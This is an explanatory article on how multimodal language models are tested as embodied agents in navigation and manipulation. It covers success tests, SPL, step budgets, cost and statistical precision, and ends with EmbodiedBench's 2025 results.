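# Testing multimodal language models as embodied agents in navigation and manipulation

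## What it means to test a multimodal model as an embodied agent

An embodied agent is a system that perceives an environment and acts in it through a physical or simulated body. A multimodal model is a language model that takes images as well as text. To control a robot with such a model, researchers give the model camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and use its output to determine what the robot does next. An embodied benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks, each with a limit on the number of actions and a test of whether the task was completed. An episode is one attempt at one task.

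The practice predates ChatGPT. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) traces it to a Google system from April 2022, in which a language model only listed the steps and other software moved the robot. Most general models stayed in that planning role for several years. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and outside researchers soon found that it could itself choose the positions of a robot's gripper.

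### One task, step by step

In a simple example, a robot stands by the door of a simulated kitchen with a cup on the counter. A program called the harness passes observations to the model, runs the model's actions on the robot and keeps a history. In the first round, the harness sends the instruction, the current camera image and a list of permitted commands, and the model replies "find a cup". The simulator moves the robot to the cup, and the harness returns a new image, often with a line of text on whether the command worked. The model then replies "pick up the cup", "find the sink" and "put down the cup" in turn, so the task takes four rounds if nothing goes wrong.

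An embodied agent's errors can start with the image. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that its system could miss small, low-contrast objects, such as a fork on a tabletop, unless the camera came close. Every later step then relied on an inventory of the room that lacked the fork, and better planning could not fix this. The paper attributes each failed episode to its earliest cause. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, 4.5% of tasks failed because the system never built a usable description of the scene, and only 1.0% failed after it had one.

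An agent can also persist in choosing the wrong action. *SkillDAG* (2026) classifies 46 failures from 140 ALFWorld episodes run with MiniMax-M2.7. In 32 of them, the agent kept repeating commands for which the environment returned "Nothing happens", most often because the object was in another room and the agent did not go there. Eight episodes ran out of steps. The other six stopped early in a wrong final state, usually with the object in the right place but without a required change, such as being cleaned.

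The robot's hand also has to do what the command asks. In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra steer a simulated two-armed robot and counted 47 grasps that closed on nothing in 42 episodes. The path-planning software also occasionally made the arm swing wildly, and the model received no new image until the swing ended. The researchers began cutting off every motion after about 0.8 seconds.

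Feedback can mislead the model even after a good grasp. The standard interface in that study reported the gripper opening the model had commanded, not the actual opening. In one episode, the model commanded an opening of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the fingers had stopped at 0.44 and were pressing on a tube with about 25 newtons from each side. The commanded opening alone doesn't show whether the gripper is holding a tube or is empty. The model can also wrongly decide that the task is finished. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) describes an egg-placing episode that the model ended as a success with the egg still on its side.

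How one mistake affects later steps is better documented for language-model agents in general than for robots, so these figures apply only loosely to robots. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) finds that 69.5% of runs with a first mistake never recover to solve the task, and that faulty actions mostly result from earlier errors in reasoning or planning. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a misread observation took a median of 8.5 steps to surface, compared with 5 for an invented fact, though the 8.5 figure is based on ten cases.

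The same loop also lets an agent correct its errors. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took eight versions of a pick-up task that GPT-6 Astra had solved and shifted every movement by a random distance averaging 10 centimetres. The model still succeeded on three. It succeeded on six when the camera images were mirrored left to right. Eight episodes per condition are too few to estimate a success rate, but in at least one, an early movement ended far to the right of the object and later attempts closed the distance.

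### The loop as a decision process

*EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests in four simulated environments, defines the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process with a language instruction added. "Partially observable" means the agent receives images rather than the underlying facts. "Markov" means what happens next depends only on the present state and the action. The definition has seven parts, (*S*, *A*, Ω, *T*, *O*, *L*, *R*).

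| Symbol | Meaning | In the cup task |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | All possible states of the environment; the agent has no direct access to the current one | Where the cup, the sink and the robot are |
| *A* | The actions open to the agent | "Find a cup", or a set of numbers for an arm |
| Ω | The possible observations, each a camera image *I* | A view of the counter with a kettle hiding half the cup |
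| *T* | The transition: how an action changes the state | "Put down" moves the cup from the hand to the basin |
| *O* | The link between the state and the image | The camera shows only the side of the room it faces |
| *L* | The instruction | "Put the cup in the sink" |
| *R* | The goal test: 1 if the state satisfies *L*, otherwise 0 | 1 once the cup is in the sink |

At step *t* the agent has a history of past actions and images, *h*ₜ = (*a*₀, *I*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *I*ₜ). Its policy, π(*a*ₜ | *L*, *h*ₜ), is the probability that it picks action *a*ₜ given the instruction *L* and that history. The aim is to maximize E[*r*_τ], where *r*_τ is the result of the goal test at the final step τ. That result is either 1 or 0, so its average over many episodes is the success rate.

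The goal test checks the hidden state, so if the cup has rolled behind the tap, the agent gets no credit for reporting that the job is complete. The test also covers only the conditions its designers included. One that checks only the cup would pass an agent that put the cup in the right place but left the refrigerator open. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, the Joint Research Team (2026) built a prototype household test and found that the model could lose track of changes it had caused along the way, including a refrigerator left open.

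In practice, the harness determines how much of *h*ₜ reaches the model. Yang and colleagues mostly supplied only the current image, because models in early 2025 handled multiple images poorly. Zhang and colleagues kept the images from the last two observations, and Wang and colleagues kept all images. The policy under test is therefore the model and its harness together, so two papers that name the same model may have tested rather different agents.

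### High-level and low-level actions

An action is low-level if it specifies movement directly, such as "move forward 0.1 m." For a robot arm, Yang and colleagues use seven numbers, [*X*, *Y*, *Z*, roll, pitch, yaw, gripper]. The first three shift the hand along the three axes of space, the next three turn it, and the last opens or closes the gripper. To suit a language model, they divide the range of positions into 100 steps and the range of rotations into 120, so a command looks like [57, 61, 20, 10, 60, 25, 1].

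A high-level action is a named sequence of such movements. "Find a towel" might involve turning some number of degrees, scanning for a towel and moving towards it, all of which the simulator or another controller carries out.

What a score measures depends heavily on which actions the agent can take. If "pick up the cup" is a single action, the agent has to decide that picking up comes next, but it doesn't have to work out the grasp. If it can only send arm positions, it must estimate the cup's three-dimensional position from flat images and decide from which side to approach. Zhang and colleagues left out ready-made pick and place commands because these would solve part of the task outside the model. Even the format of a low-level command matters. When Wang and colleagues asked for offsets from the hand's current position instead of absolute coordinates, the arm struck objects 20 times in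 42 episodes, up from 7.

### Three ways to put a model in control

**A planner above separate skills.** Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built SayCan, the Google system of April 2022. The robot had a stock of short skills, such as "find a sponge", and the system picked the next one by multiplying two probabilities:

score of a skill = P(the skill is a useful next step, given the instruction) × P(the skill will succeed from the current state)

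The language model supplied the usefulness term, and separately trained networks called value functions supplied the feasibility term from the robot's observations. With the robot still at the door, "pick up the cup" may be useful but has almost no chance of success, so "find a cup" scores highest. The robot carries out that step, the system adds it to the list of steps taken, and the scoring repeats until "done" scores highest.

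Human raters judged SayCan's plans correct for 84% of 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, and its executions successful for 74%. In a real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the value functions, the share of correct plans fell to 67%. This arrangement can leave a wide gap between planning and execution. On 21 requests involving a drawer, every plan was correct but only a third of the executions succeeded. SayCan also had little ability to detect a failed skill, because it received information about the environment only through the value functions when it chose the next skill.

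*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) replaced the separate skills with a network trained to output movements. The researchers took models already trained on images and text from the web and trained them further on a mix of web data and demonstrations that 13 robots had gathered over 17 months in an office kitchen. They wrote each action as text, using a short string of numbers: a flag for ending the episode, three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. They rounded every continuous value to one of 256 levels. The result is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. RT-2 could apply web knowledge to a command, for example by moving an object onto a particular number, but its physical skills did not extend beyond those in the robot data. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters, produced one to three commands a second.

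In some tests, **a general model controls the robot through tools or code**, without being fine-tuned for that robot. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra one tool to move the robot's hands and one to give up. A move can set any of 14 numbers, seven for each arm. Conventional software checks the target and plans a path for the joints. If it finds the target invalid or out of reach, the model gets an error message and the robot stays still. Otherwise the arm moves, and the next observation includes the distance between the hand's target and its final position.

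GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 22.48%, while GPT-5.5 had 0.88% with identical software, including the path planner. The interface therefore cannot explain GPT-6 Astra's result on its own.

The model can also write a program instead of sending one target at a time. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that write and run code combining ready-made functions for perception and control. Wang and colleagues allowed code alongside the movement tool, and the model used it almost entirely for geometry. In 123 of 132 runs, it used code to calculate where a point in the image lay in space, for instance by tracing a line from the camera through a pixel down to the table. They call such a system a robot-use agent, by analogy with computer-use agents, and credit the term in part to Isola's essay *Robot-Use Agents* (2026).

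Tests commonly combine the general model with a vision-language-action model (VLA), which makes it hard to credit the score to the general model alone. In what the Galbot Team calls hybrid control, a VLA proposes a movement and GPT-6 Astra accepts or replaces it. On one set of 50 episodes, 85.6% of the executed steps came from the VLA. Anthropic (2026), in *Claude Plays Robotics*, found that its models completed between 0 and 5.5% of manipulation tasks by direct control and did far better when supervising a VLA.

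### What a simulator supplies and what it leaves out

A simulator is a program that stores the state of every object, computes how an action changes that state and draws what the robot's cameras would show. It provides the *S*, *T* and *O* of the definition. Because it stores the state, it can also run the goal test automatically and restore the same starting state for every model. RoboDojo, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used, has 42 tasks with 50 episodes each, or 2,100 attempts per model.

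Physical robots do not automatically provide their exact position or a verdict on success. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) reports 31 navigation episodes on a robot that provided neither. Four runs had to be stopped by hand, and the paper does not treat the overall success rate as an estimate of performance. Zhang and colleagues stopped their hardware trials after the model's actions damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt.

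Some of the information in a simulator would give the agent an unfair advantage. RoboDojo's maintainers, for example, do not accept leaderboard entries from agents that read exact distances from the simulation.

The largest omission in simulated tests is time, since most simulators pause while the model computes. The Galbot Team describes a 30-second run of robot locomotion that needed 250 calls to GPT-6 Astra, averaging 39.86 seconds each. The physics was paused for the resulting two and three-quarter hours or so of computation. In a real kitchen, someone could take the cup while the model computes. Mistakes also have fewer consequences in simulation. The Joint Research Team raised scores by allowing up to ten times the usual number of steps, but found that safety constraints, mechanical limits and the need to act in real time ruled this out on physical robots. Researchers call the resulting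 difference between simulated and real-world performance the sim-to-real gap.

### Why evaluators run whole episodes

An embodied agent has to move to see, whereas a picture fixes the view, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents*. Asking a model questions about pictures takes far fewer resources and tests recognition, but it doesn't test the separate skill of moving to see. In *VABench* (2026), removing the model's control of the camera lowered the success rate by between 9.64 and 29.64 percentage points.

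An agent can also answer questions correctly after failing to explore, so an evaluator who counts only the answers would miss the failure. In *Answering Without Arriving*, Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) sent an agent through multi-room scenes to find targets and answer questions about them. It reached no target in 200 episodes but still answered 45.5% of the questions correctly, within 0.1 percentage points of the same model's score without images. When the model was shown what it would have seen along the correct route, it answered 57.4% correctly.

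Testing a whole episode does catch that failure, but the measurement is less specific. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026) divides success into perception, knowledge, control and environment, and notes that the same success rate can come from good knowledge with clumsy control or from poor knowledge with good control.

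## How an episode is scored

Almost every score in this field is a success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent passes a yes-or-no test. Small changes to that test, or to how long the agent may try, can move the rate by tens of percentage points.

### Writing the success test

Designers write the success test for a household task as a list of conditions on the final state. For example, Yang and colleagues use the instruction "Put washed lettuce in the refrigerator", which requires the lettuce to be clean and in the refrigerator. The episode counts as a success only if both conditions hold, regardless of the order of the agent's actions.

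In navigation, success usually depends mainly on the agent's distance from the goal. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) recommends measuring this distance along the shortest walkable route (the geodesic distance) rather than in a straight line, since an agent one metre from the goal may have a wall in between. It also recommends that the agent signal that it has finished with a dedicated "done" or "stop" action. Some earlier tests ended the episode as soon as the agent came close enough, which gives credit to an agent that reaches the goal by chance without recognizing it.

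The stop rule is strict. In R2R-CE, a test in which the agent follows a written route description through 3D scans of real buildings, the agent must stop within 3 m of the route's end. *Embodied Agents Take Control* describes an episode in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 failed because it stopped 3.03 m from the goal, just short of a bar counter. An agent also fails if it is at the goal when its budget runs out but has not issued the stop command.

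An object search must meet more conditions to count as a success. In *ObjectNav Revisited*, Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020) proposed four: the agent issues a stop, it is somewhere a robot of its size can stand, it is within a set distance of the object's surface (they suggest 1 m), and the object is in view. They accept any object of the right category. Garg and colleagues accept only one designated object, which must be within 1.5 m and fill at least 0.5% of the image. However, their prompt tells the agent to finish once an object of that type is visible, so an agent that followed it and stopped as soon as it saw a chair across the room would fail.

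The choice of distance threshold affects the success rate even when a person does the task. In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, a volunteer searched for objects in scanned homes using the same camera view and commands as the models. The volunteer succeeded in 43% of episodes with a threshold of 0.1 m, 79% with 0.25 m, and 85% with 1 m. The volunteer estimated their own success rate at over 95%.

Part of the remaining gap comes from incomplete labels. The scoring program measures the distance to viewpoints marked around each labelled object. Claude Opus 5.5 once stopped in front of a television that nobody had labelled, and the episode counted as a failure because the nearest labelled one was 11.3 m away. In another episode it stopped beside a kitchen island with the sink in view, but the accepted viewpoints were all on other sides of the island, the nearest 1.61 m away. The paper therefore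 reports a second score that gives credit for stopping with the target in view.

### Success rate, SPL and related measures

Let *N* be the number of episodes, and let *S*ᵢ be 1 if episode *i* succeeds and 0 if it fails. Then:

success rate = (1/*N*) Σ *S*ᵢ

Anderson and colleagues also introduced SPL, or success weighted by path length, which gives less credit for detours:

SPL = (1/*N*) Σ *S*ᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(*p*ᵢ, ℓᵢ)

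Here ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and *p*ᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. If the shortest path is 8 m and the agent walks 10 m, it earns 8/10 = 0.8 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The "max" keeps the credit from exceeding 1 when an agent walks less than ℓᵢ because it stopped slightly short of the goal but within the threshold.

An SPL of 0.5 can mean that the agent succeeds half the time and always takes the shortest route, or that it always succeeds but walks twice as far as it needs to. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average credit per successful episode, which distinguishes the two cases. On R2R-CE, Claude Opus 5 had a success rate of 70.7% and an SPL of 55.2%, while Claude Fable 5 had 68.3% and 58.0%. Opus 5 reached the goal slightly more often but took less direct routes, averaging 0.78 per success compared with 0.85 for Fable 5.

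Batra and colleagues list several known flaws in SPL. The penalty for a detour depends on the length of the route. For example, 2 extra metres reduce the credit to 0.8 on an 8 m path, but only to 0.94 on a 30 m path. SPL scores from datasets with different path lengths are therefore not comparable. SPL also does not penalise turning on the spot. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that it does not penalise pausing either, and that the shortest path can be slower than a longer one if it requires tight turns.

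An agent that ignores the instruction but finds the goal anyway can also score well on SPL, because the original R2R routes all run directly to the goal. To address this, *Stay on the Path* (2019) introduced longer routes, made by joining pairs of the original ones, and a measure of how closely the agent keeps to the described path.

Success rate and SPL both score a near miss as zero, the same as an agent that never moved. Navigation error and oracle success help distinguish such failures. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) includes both among the field's usual metrics. Navigation error is the distance between the agent's final position and the goal, averaged over episodes. Oracle success is the share of episodes in which the agent came within the success threshold at any point, even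 if it didn't stop there.

A gap between oracle success and ordinary success suggests a stopping problem. On R2R-CE, Claude Haiku 5.5 had 58.3% oracle success but only 49.0% success, so in about one episode in eleven it reached the goal area but failed to stop there. For Claude Fable 5.1, the gap was under 4 points. Average navigation error has to be interpreted more carefully because a few bad episodes can skew it. Claude Opus 5.5 once followed a red carpet through six rooms and stopped 34 m from the goal. That one episode adds 0.34 m to a 100-episode average of roughly 3 m.

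For tasks with several conditions, an evaluator can give partial credit. Yang and colleagues count the share of conditions met. If the task is to wash lettuce and put it in the refrigerator, an agent that washes it but leaves it on the counter gets 50% partial credit and 0 for task success. Partial credit can change the ranking of models. In their 2025 results on one set of household tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed more tasks than Gemini 1.5 Pro (64.0% against 62.3%), but Gemini met more of the conditions (67.4% against 65.3%). Task success is more relevant to someone who needs the whole task done, while partial credit is more useful for telling weak agents apart when nearly all of them score zero on task success.

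### What a step budget counts

A step budget caps the number of actions in an episode, but how far one action moves the agent varies widely between tests. Some navigation tests use a fixed network of viewpoints, and each action moves the agent instantly from one viewpoint to the next. In R2R-CE, one action is a 0.25 m move or a 15-degree turn. A full look around therefore takes 24 steps, and the average 9 m route in the 100-episode sample takes at least 36. A result such as "solved within 40 steps" is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of test was used.

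*Embodied Agents Take Control* sets three limits per R2R-CE episode: 500 movement steps, 200 model calls and 2,400 seconds, though one of its harnesses could not enforce the call limit. Requesting a new image uses a call but no steps. In a variant where the model could choose among suggested waypoints, the harness turned the robot towards the chosen waypoint without using any steps, so the robot could travel farther within the 500-step limit.

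Scoring also differs in how it treats failed actions. In R2R-CE, walking into an obstacle counts the same as walking forward. In one episode, the robot was stuck at a doorway and its camera view was the same at step 191 as at step 87, yet the harness reported every forward move as executed. Yang and colleagues end an episode early if the model produces more than ten invalid actions, or if it returns an empty plan because it incorrectly classifies the task as complete.

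Rules for ending episodes early can also cut off sensible behaviour. Garg and colleagues allow three times as many actions as the reference route needs, but their harness also ends an episode after eight steps in a row without the agent changing position. An agent that looks around in 30-degree turns would be cut off after turning 240 degrees. This rule ended 172 of the 200 episodes in which their agent reached no target, and the median episode lasted only nine actions. The agent may well have been poor at exploring, but such short episodes give little evidence either way.

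Many harnesses let the model send several actions at once. Yang and colleagues count each call to the model as a planner step and each executed action as an environment step, and only environment steps count towards the cap. In their manipulation tasks, GPT-4o averaged 2.6 planner steps and 12.9 environment steps per episode. Longer plans require fewer calls, but the model gets no new image until the plan ends or an action fails. If an action is invalid, the model must plan again from the current state.

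When the step limit is tight, the success rate does not distinguish a slow agent from an incapable one. With a limit of 20 steps, an agent that would have reached the goal on step 22 scores zero, and so does one that would never have reached it. Yang and colleagues set limits of 30, 20 or 15 steps depending on the task. In manipulation, where the limit was 15, GPT-4o averaged 12.9 steps and succeeded in 28.9% of episodes. It is unknown how many of the other episodes it would have completed with 30 steps.

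Failures are easier to interpret with a looser step budget. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 failed 18 of 100 R2R-CE episodes. All 18 ended because the model chose to stop, seven of them within the first 100 of the 500 steps, so a larger budget alone would not have changed the results.

However, a loose budget rewards an agent that finds its target by searching everywhere, and on a physical robot every extra movement takes time and carries some risk. One solution is to run the test with a generous limit and report the success rate at that limit and several smaller ones. If the rate is still climbing at the largest limit, the budget is limiting the agent's success rate.

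### Time, money and the paused clock

Agents with nearly equal success rates can differ several-fold in cost. On R2R-CE, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 83.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.3%, a difference well within the noise. But an average episode cost $0.68 and took 202 seconds with Fable 5.1, compared with $0.21 and 108 seconds with Opus 5.5. Lassiter and Bent note that agent evaluations have often not accounted for such differences. Reporting cost and time also shows progress that the success rate doesn't measure. From Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, the success rate rose from 70.7% to 82.3%, while the median cost of an episode fell from $0.70 to $0.14 and the median time from 3.8 minutes to 66 seconds.

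Besides the model, the cost figures depend on the vendors' list prices, which can change at any time, and the time figures depend on the servers. Calls to the Qwen models took 11 to 19 seconds each, compared with 3 to 7 seconds for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. As a result, several Qwen models reached the 2,400-second limit in 14% to 23% of their episodes. Those episodes count as failures, though some might have succeeded on a faster server.

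The simulator pauses during each call, so the picture is still accurate when the robot acts, and recording the time does not correct for this. Claude Fable 5.1 took about 5 seconds per call, in which a person walking at an ordinary pace would cover about 7 m. In a real corridor, the robot would be acting on a picture that is 5 seconds old.

Because the simulator pauses during each model call, success rate, SPL and step counts would be the same even if each call took 50 seconds. This delay matters little for putting lettuce in a refrigerator, where the objects stay in place, but it matters a great deal for catching a cup as it slips or stopping for a child, and evaluators cannot test either in a paused simulator. They could let the simulated clock run during each call, but then a busy server would lower the model's score. Trials on physical robots, which a later section covers, include these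 delays automatically.

### How precise a score is

If an agent succeeds in 83 of 100 episodes, its long-run success rate may be somewhat higher or lower than 83%. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. With *n* episodes, an observed success rate *p* and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

half-width = *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

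For 83 successes in 100, the centre is 0.818 and the half-width is 0.073, so the interval runs from about 74% to 89%. For 19 successes in 20, it runs from about 76% to 99%, so a robot with that demonstration record could still have a true failure rate of one in five.

Scores on small subsets are even less precise. Most of Yang and colleagues' manipulation subsets have 48 tasks, so each episode counts for 2.1 percentage points. On the basic subset, GPT-4o scored 39.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.5%, or 19 successes versus 18. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's score runs from about 27% to 54%.

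Some papers report a narrower range that measures something different. *Embodied Agents Take Control* gives Claude Fable 5.1's R2R-CE score as 83.0 ± 1.7, the mean and standard deviation of three runs on the same 100 episodes. The 1.7 shows how much the score changes when the model repeats those episodes, but predicting performance in a new building requires knowing how much it would change with a different 100 episodes. The three runs also don't amount to 300 separate episodes.

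Testing every model on the same episodes makes comparisons between them more precise. If two models both solve the easy episodes and both fail the impossible ones, only the episodes on which they differ show which is better. An evaluator with episode-by-episode results can sometimes detect a real difference even when the two models' confidence intervals overlap.

### Repeated tasks and rare accidents

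Even a high success rate per step or per task can lead to frequent failures over a long sequence. If a task takes 20 steps and each step works 98% of the time, the chance that all of them work is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If a robot completes 90% of its tasks, the chance of completing ten in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. To complete ten in a row 90% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99% per task.

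Showing that accidents are rare takes even more runs. Suppose a robot completes 30 runs without an accident. If the true accident rate were 9.5% per run, the chance of 30 clean runs would be 0.905³⁰, or about 5%. So at 95% confidence, 30 clean runs are still consistent with an accident rate near 10%. At that rate, a robot doing ten tasks a day would have about one accident a day. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the accident rate after *n* clean runs is 3/*n*, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 clean runs, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

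All of this arithmetic assumes that each step or run has the same chance of success, regardless of how earlier ones went. Embodied agents break this assumption. An agent that notices a missed grasp can try again, so a failed step need not ruin the task. Errors can also cluster, as when one wrong turn makes the next ten moves useless. For the same 98% average, clustering leaves more episodes with no errors, so the true figure may be above 67%.

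There is strong evidence that outcomes on the same episode are not independent. Half of Claude Opus 5.5's 18 failures in the R2R-CE run were on episodes that it failed in all three runs. If every episode had the same 18% chance of failure on each attempt, fewer than one in 100 would fail three times. Successes also repeat. Five models each solved the same 39 episodes in all three of their runs. If each attempt had succeeded independently at the model's average rate, we would expect about two such episodes.

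The failures also cluster by place. Three scenes accounted for 11 of the 18, and one scene, a palace museum, accounted for six. Episodes in the same building share its confusing features, so 100 episodes from a few buildings provide less information than 100 from separate buildings. The true uncertainty range is therefore wider than 74% to 89%.

An average success rate of 90% can describe very different robots. One robot might fail each of ten chores one time in ten, while another might always complete nine of them and never manage the tenth. The first completes the whole list about 35% of the time and the second never does, but the second is easier to live with because its owner knows which chore to do by hand. The limit on accidents applies only to conditions like those in the test, so thirty accident-free runs in a laboratory without glass doors provide no limit on how often the robot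 will walk into one.

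## EmbodiedBench and its four simulated environments

EmbodiedBench, a 2025 benchmark by Yang and colleagues, reports separate scores for four simulated environments and for five or six skills within each, because an average success rate can hide which tasks a robot can and cannot do.

Earlier benchmarks each did part of what EmbodiedBench does. ALFRED (2020) is a large set of household instructions for a simulated robot, but came without a way to test general language models. LoTa-Bench (2024) provided a way to test them on household planning, but gave them only text. Embodied Agent Interface (2024) also used only text, though it scored separate parts of the planning process as well as the outcome. VisualAgentBench (2024) gave models images and covered household tasks and Minecraft, but tested only high-level actions and did not break its results down by skill. Yang and colleagues built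 EmbodiedBench to test multimodal models on both planning and direct movement, and to find out which skills they lacked.

### The environments and their actions

EmbodiedBench has 1,128 tasks. In EB-ALFRED and EB-Habitat, the model plans household chores with high-level actions. In EB-Navigation and EB-Manipulation, it chooses the movements.

| Environment | Simulator | Tasks | What the model can choose | Step limit |
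|---|---|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED | AI2-THOR | 300 | 171 to 298 named actions, depending on the room | 30 |
| EB-Habitat | Habitat 2.0 | 300 | 70 named actions | 30 |
| EB-Navigation | AI2-THOR | 300 | 8 short movements | 20 |
| EB-Manipulation | CoppeliaSim | 228 | Seven numbers for an arm and its gripper | 15 |

**EB-ALFRED** takes its household tasks from ALFRED. Many involve cleaning, heating or cooling an object and then putting it somewhere. The model can use eight kinds of action: find, pick up, put down, open, close, turn on, turn off and slice. "Find" takes the robot to any object in the scene, including one it has not yet seen, so the model rarely has to search and mainly has to choose the correct sequence of actions.

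The simulator came from LoTa-Bench, and Yang and colleagues corrected several faults in it that could lower a model's score even when it planned well. "Put down" could leave an object on top of the sink instead of in it, so a correct plan would fail. Some instructions mentioned a potato when the task involved a tomato. The simulator also could not handle tasks with two objects of the same type.

**EB-Habitat** uses chores from an existing test, Language Rearrangement, such as moving a toy airplane to a counter. The robot can travel only to furniture and other places that hold objects, not to the objects themselves. If the instruction doesn't give the airplane's location, the robot may have to visit several places to find it.

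In **EB-Navigation**, the robot must get close to an object in a room. It can move 0.25 m forward, backward, left or right, turn 90 degrees either way, or tilt its camera 30 degrees up or down. The model receives only the camera image and a message on whether the last action worked, with no coordinates. The task counts as complete once the robot is within a set distance of the object. The eight actions don't include the "stop" that Anderson and colleagues recommend, so an agent can succeed without recognizing that it has arrived.

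In **EB-Manipulation**, the model controls a simulated Franka Panda arm at a table. The four kinds of task are placing an object in a container, stacking objects, fitting a shape into a sorter and wiping the table.

### Six kinds of instruction

Yang and colleagues divided the tasks into subsets that each emphasize one skill.

| Subset | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Carrying out a plainly worded task | "Pick up the star and place it into the silver container" |
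| Common sense | Working out which object an indirect description means | A refrigerator becomes something that keeps food fresh for several days |
| Complex instruction | Finding the request within a longer text | Remarks about a ticking clock and chopped onions surround a request to go to the stove |
| Spatial awareness | Identifying objects by position | "Pick up the left object and place it into the front container" |
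| Visual appearance | Identifying objects by colour or shape | "Find the rectangular yellowish object with a soft and smooth surface" |
| Long horizon | Completing a long sequence of actions | Slice an apple, put the knife in a bowl, heat a slice and put it on the table |

Each household environment has 50 tasks per subset. EB-Navigation has 60 per subset and no spatial awareness tasks. EB-Manipulation has no long-horizon tasks, and its subsets have 48 tasks each, except for visual appearance, which has 36.

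The subsets isolate a skill better in some environments than in others. In EB-ALFRED, most of the common sense and complex instruction tasks are base tasks that GPT-4o reworded, so a difference in score between these subsets and the base subset mainly reflects the wording. In EB-Habitat, the subsets come from separate parts of the older benchmark, so the chores differ as well as the wording.

GPT-4o was used to help write the test but had no obvious advantage on it. It scored 54% on EB-ALFRED's common sense subset, below Claude 3.5 Sonnet (66%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (64%). The added text in the complex instructions also did little to lower scores on EB-ALFRED. All three models scored 2 to 4 points higher on those tasks than on the base tasks, a difference of only one or two tasks out of 50.

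### From prompt to plan

All models use the same basic pipeline. In EB-ALFRED, the prompt begins with a numbered list of actions and the rules for using them. For example, the robot can pick up an object only if the object is nearby and not inside something closed, and the robot's hand is empty. The rest of the prompt contains, in order, ten worked examples, general advice, the history of actions and feedback, and the instruction. The model also receives a 500 × 500-pixel image from the robot's camera.

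The model replies in JSON, a text format that a program can read. It goes through five steps:

1. Describe the current image.
2. Reflect on earlier actions and their results.
3. Reason about how to reach the goal.
4. Write a plan in words.
5. Convert the plan into numbered actions or arm positions.

In the household environments, one plan can contain up to 20 actions. On EB-ALFRED, GPT-4o averaged 4.4 plans and 16.3 actions per episode.

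One task in Yang and colleagues' episode records is "Put a pan with an apple in it in the fridge". Gemini 1.5 Pro planned to pick up the pan and then the apple, which the rules don't allow because the robot's hand would already be full. Claude 3.5 Sonnet planned a more sensible order, which was to carry the apple to the pan, put it down and then pick up the pan, but it also failed. None of the models on record completed the task.

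Some models also have trouble with the reply format. Yang and colleagues found that InternVL2.5-8B, a small open-weight model, averaged 8 format errors per EB-ALFRED episode. It completed only 2% of the tasks, and part of that failure may have had little to do with household planning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.5 format errors per episode but still completed 64% of the tasks.

### How much help the manipulation tasks give

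Choosing arm positions from a camera image alone was very hard for the models of early 2025, so Yang and colleagues gave them several kinds of help in EB-Manipulation:

- **Whole-number coordinates.** Positions and angles are whole numbers, so the model never has to output a decimal.
- **Detection boxes.** A separate vision program draws a numbered box around each object in the image.
- **Object positions.** The prompt lists the three-dimensional coordinates of every numbered object, in the same units that the model uses for its commands.
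- **Motion planning.** The model gives a target for the gripper, and the simulator works out how to move the arm there.

The model still has to work out which numbered object the instruction refers to. It also has to choose the gripper's angle and height, and the order of the movements.

In one task recorded by Yang and colleagues, the models had to stack a navy cylinder on top of a maroon one. Qwen2.5-VL-72B identified the navy cylinder at [51, 42, 18] and the maroon one at [63, 58, 17], and it completed the task. Gemini 2.0 Flash used the same coordinates but matched the colours to them differently. It identified the navy cylinder at [37, 64, 17], where Qwen2.5-VL-72B had identified a red one, and it failed the task.

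Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified all the cylinders exactly as Qwen2.5-VL-72B had and wrote nearly the same plan, but it also failed. Its mistake must have come later, when it turned the plan into gripper positions or when the arm carried them out. A model can therefore describe the scene and plan correctly but still fail the task, even when it doesn't have to estimate any distances.

### Scores in 2025

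The scores below are percentages of tasks completed. They are now mainly of historical interest because the leading developers have since released several generations of models.

| Model | EB-ALFRED | EB-Habitat | EB-Navigation | EB-Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 59.0 | 57.7 | 28.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0 | 68.0 | 44.7 | 25.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.7 | 58.7 | 45.0 | 28.5 |
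| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.3 | 56.3 | 24.3 | 21.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52.3 | 42.3 | 48.7 | 16.7 |
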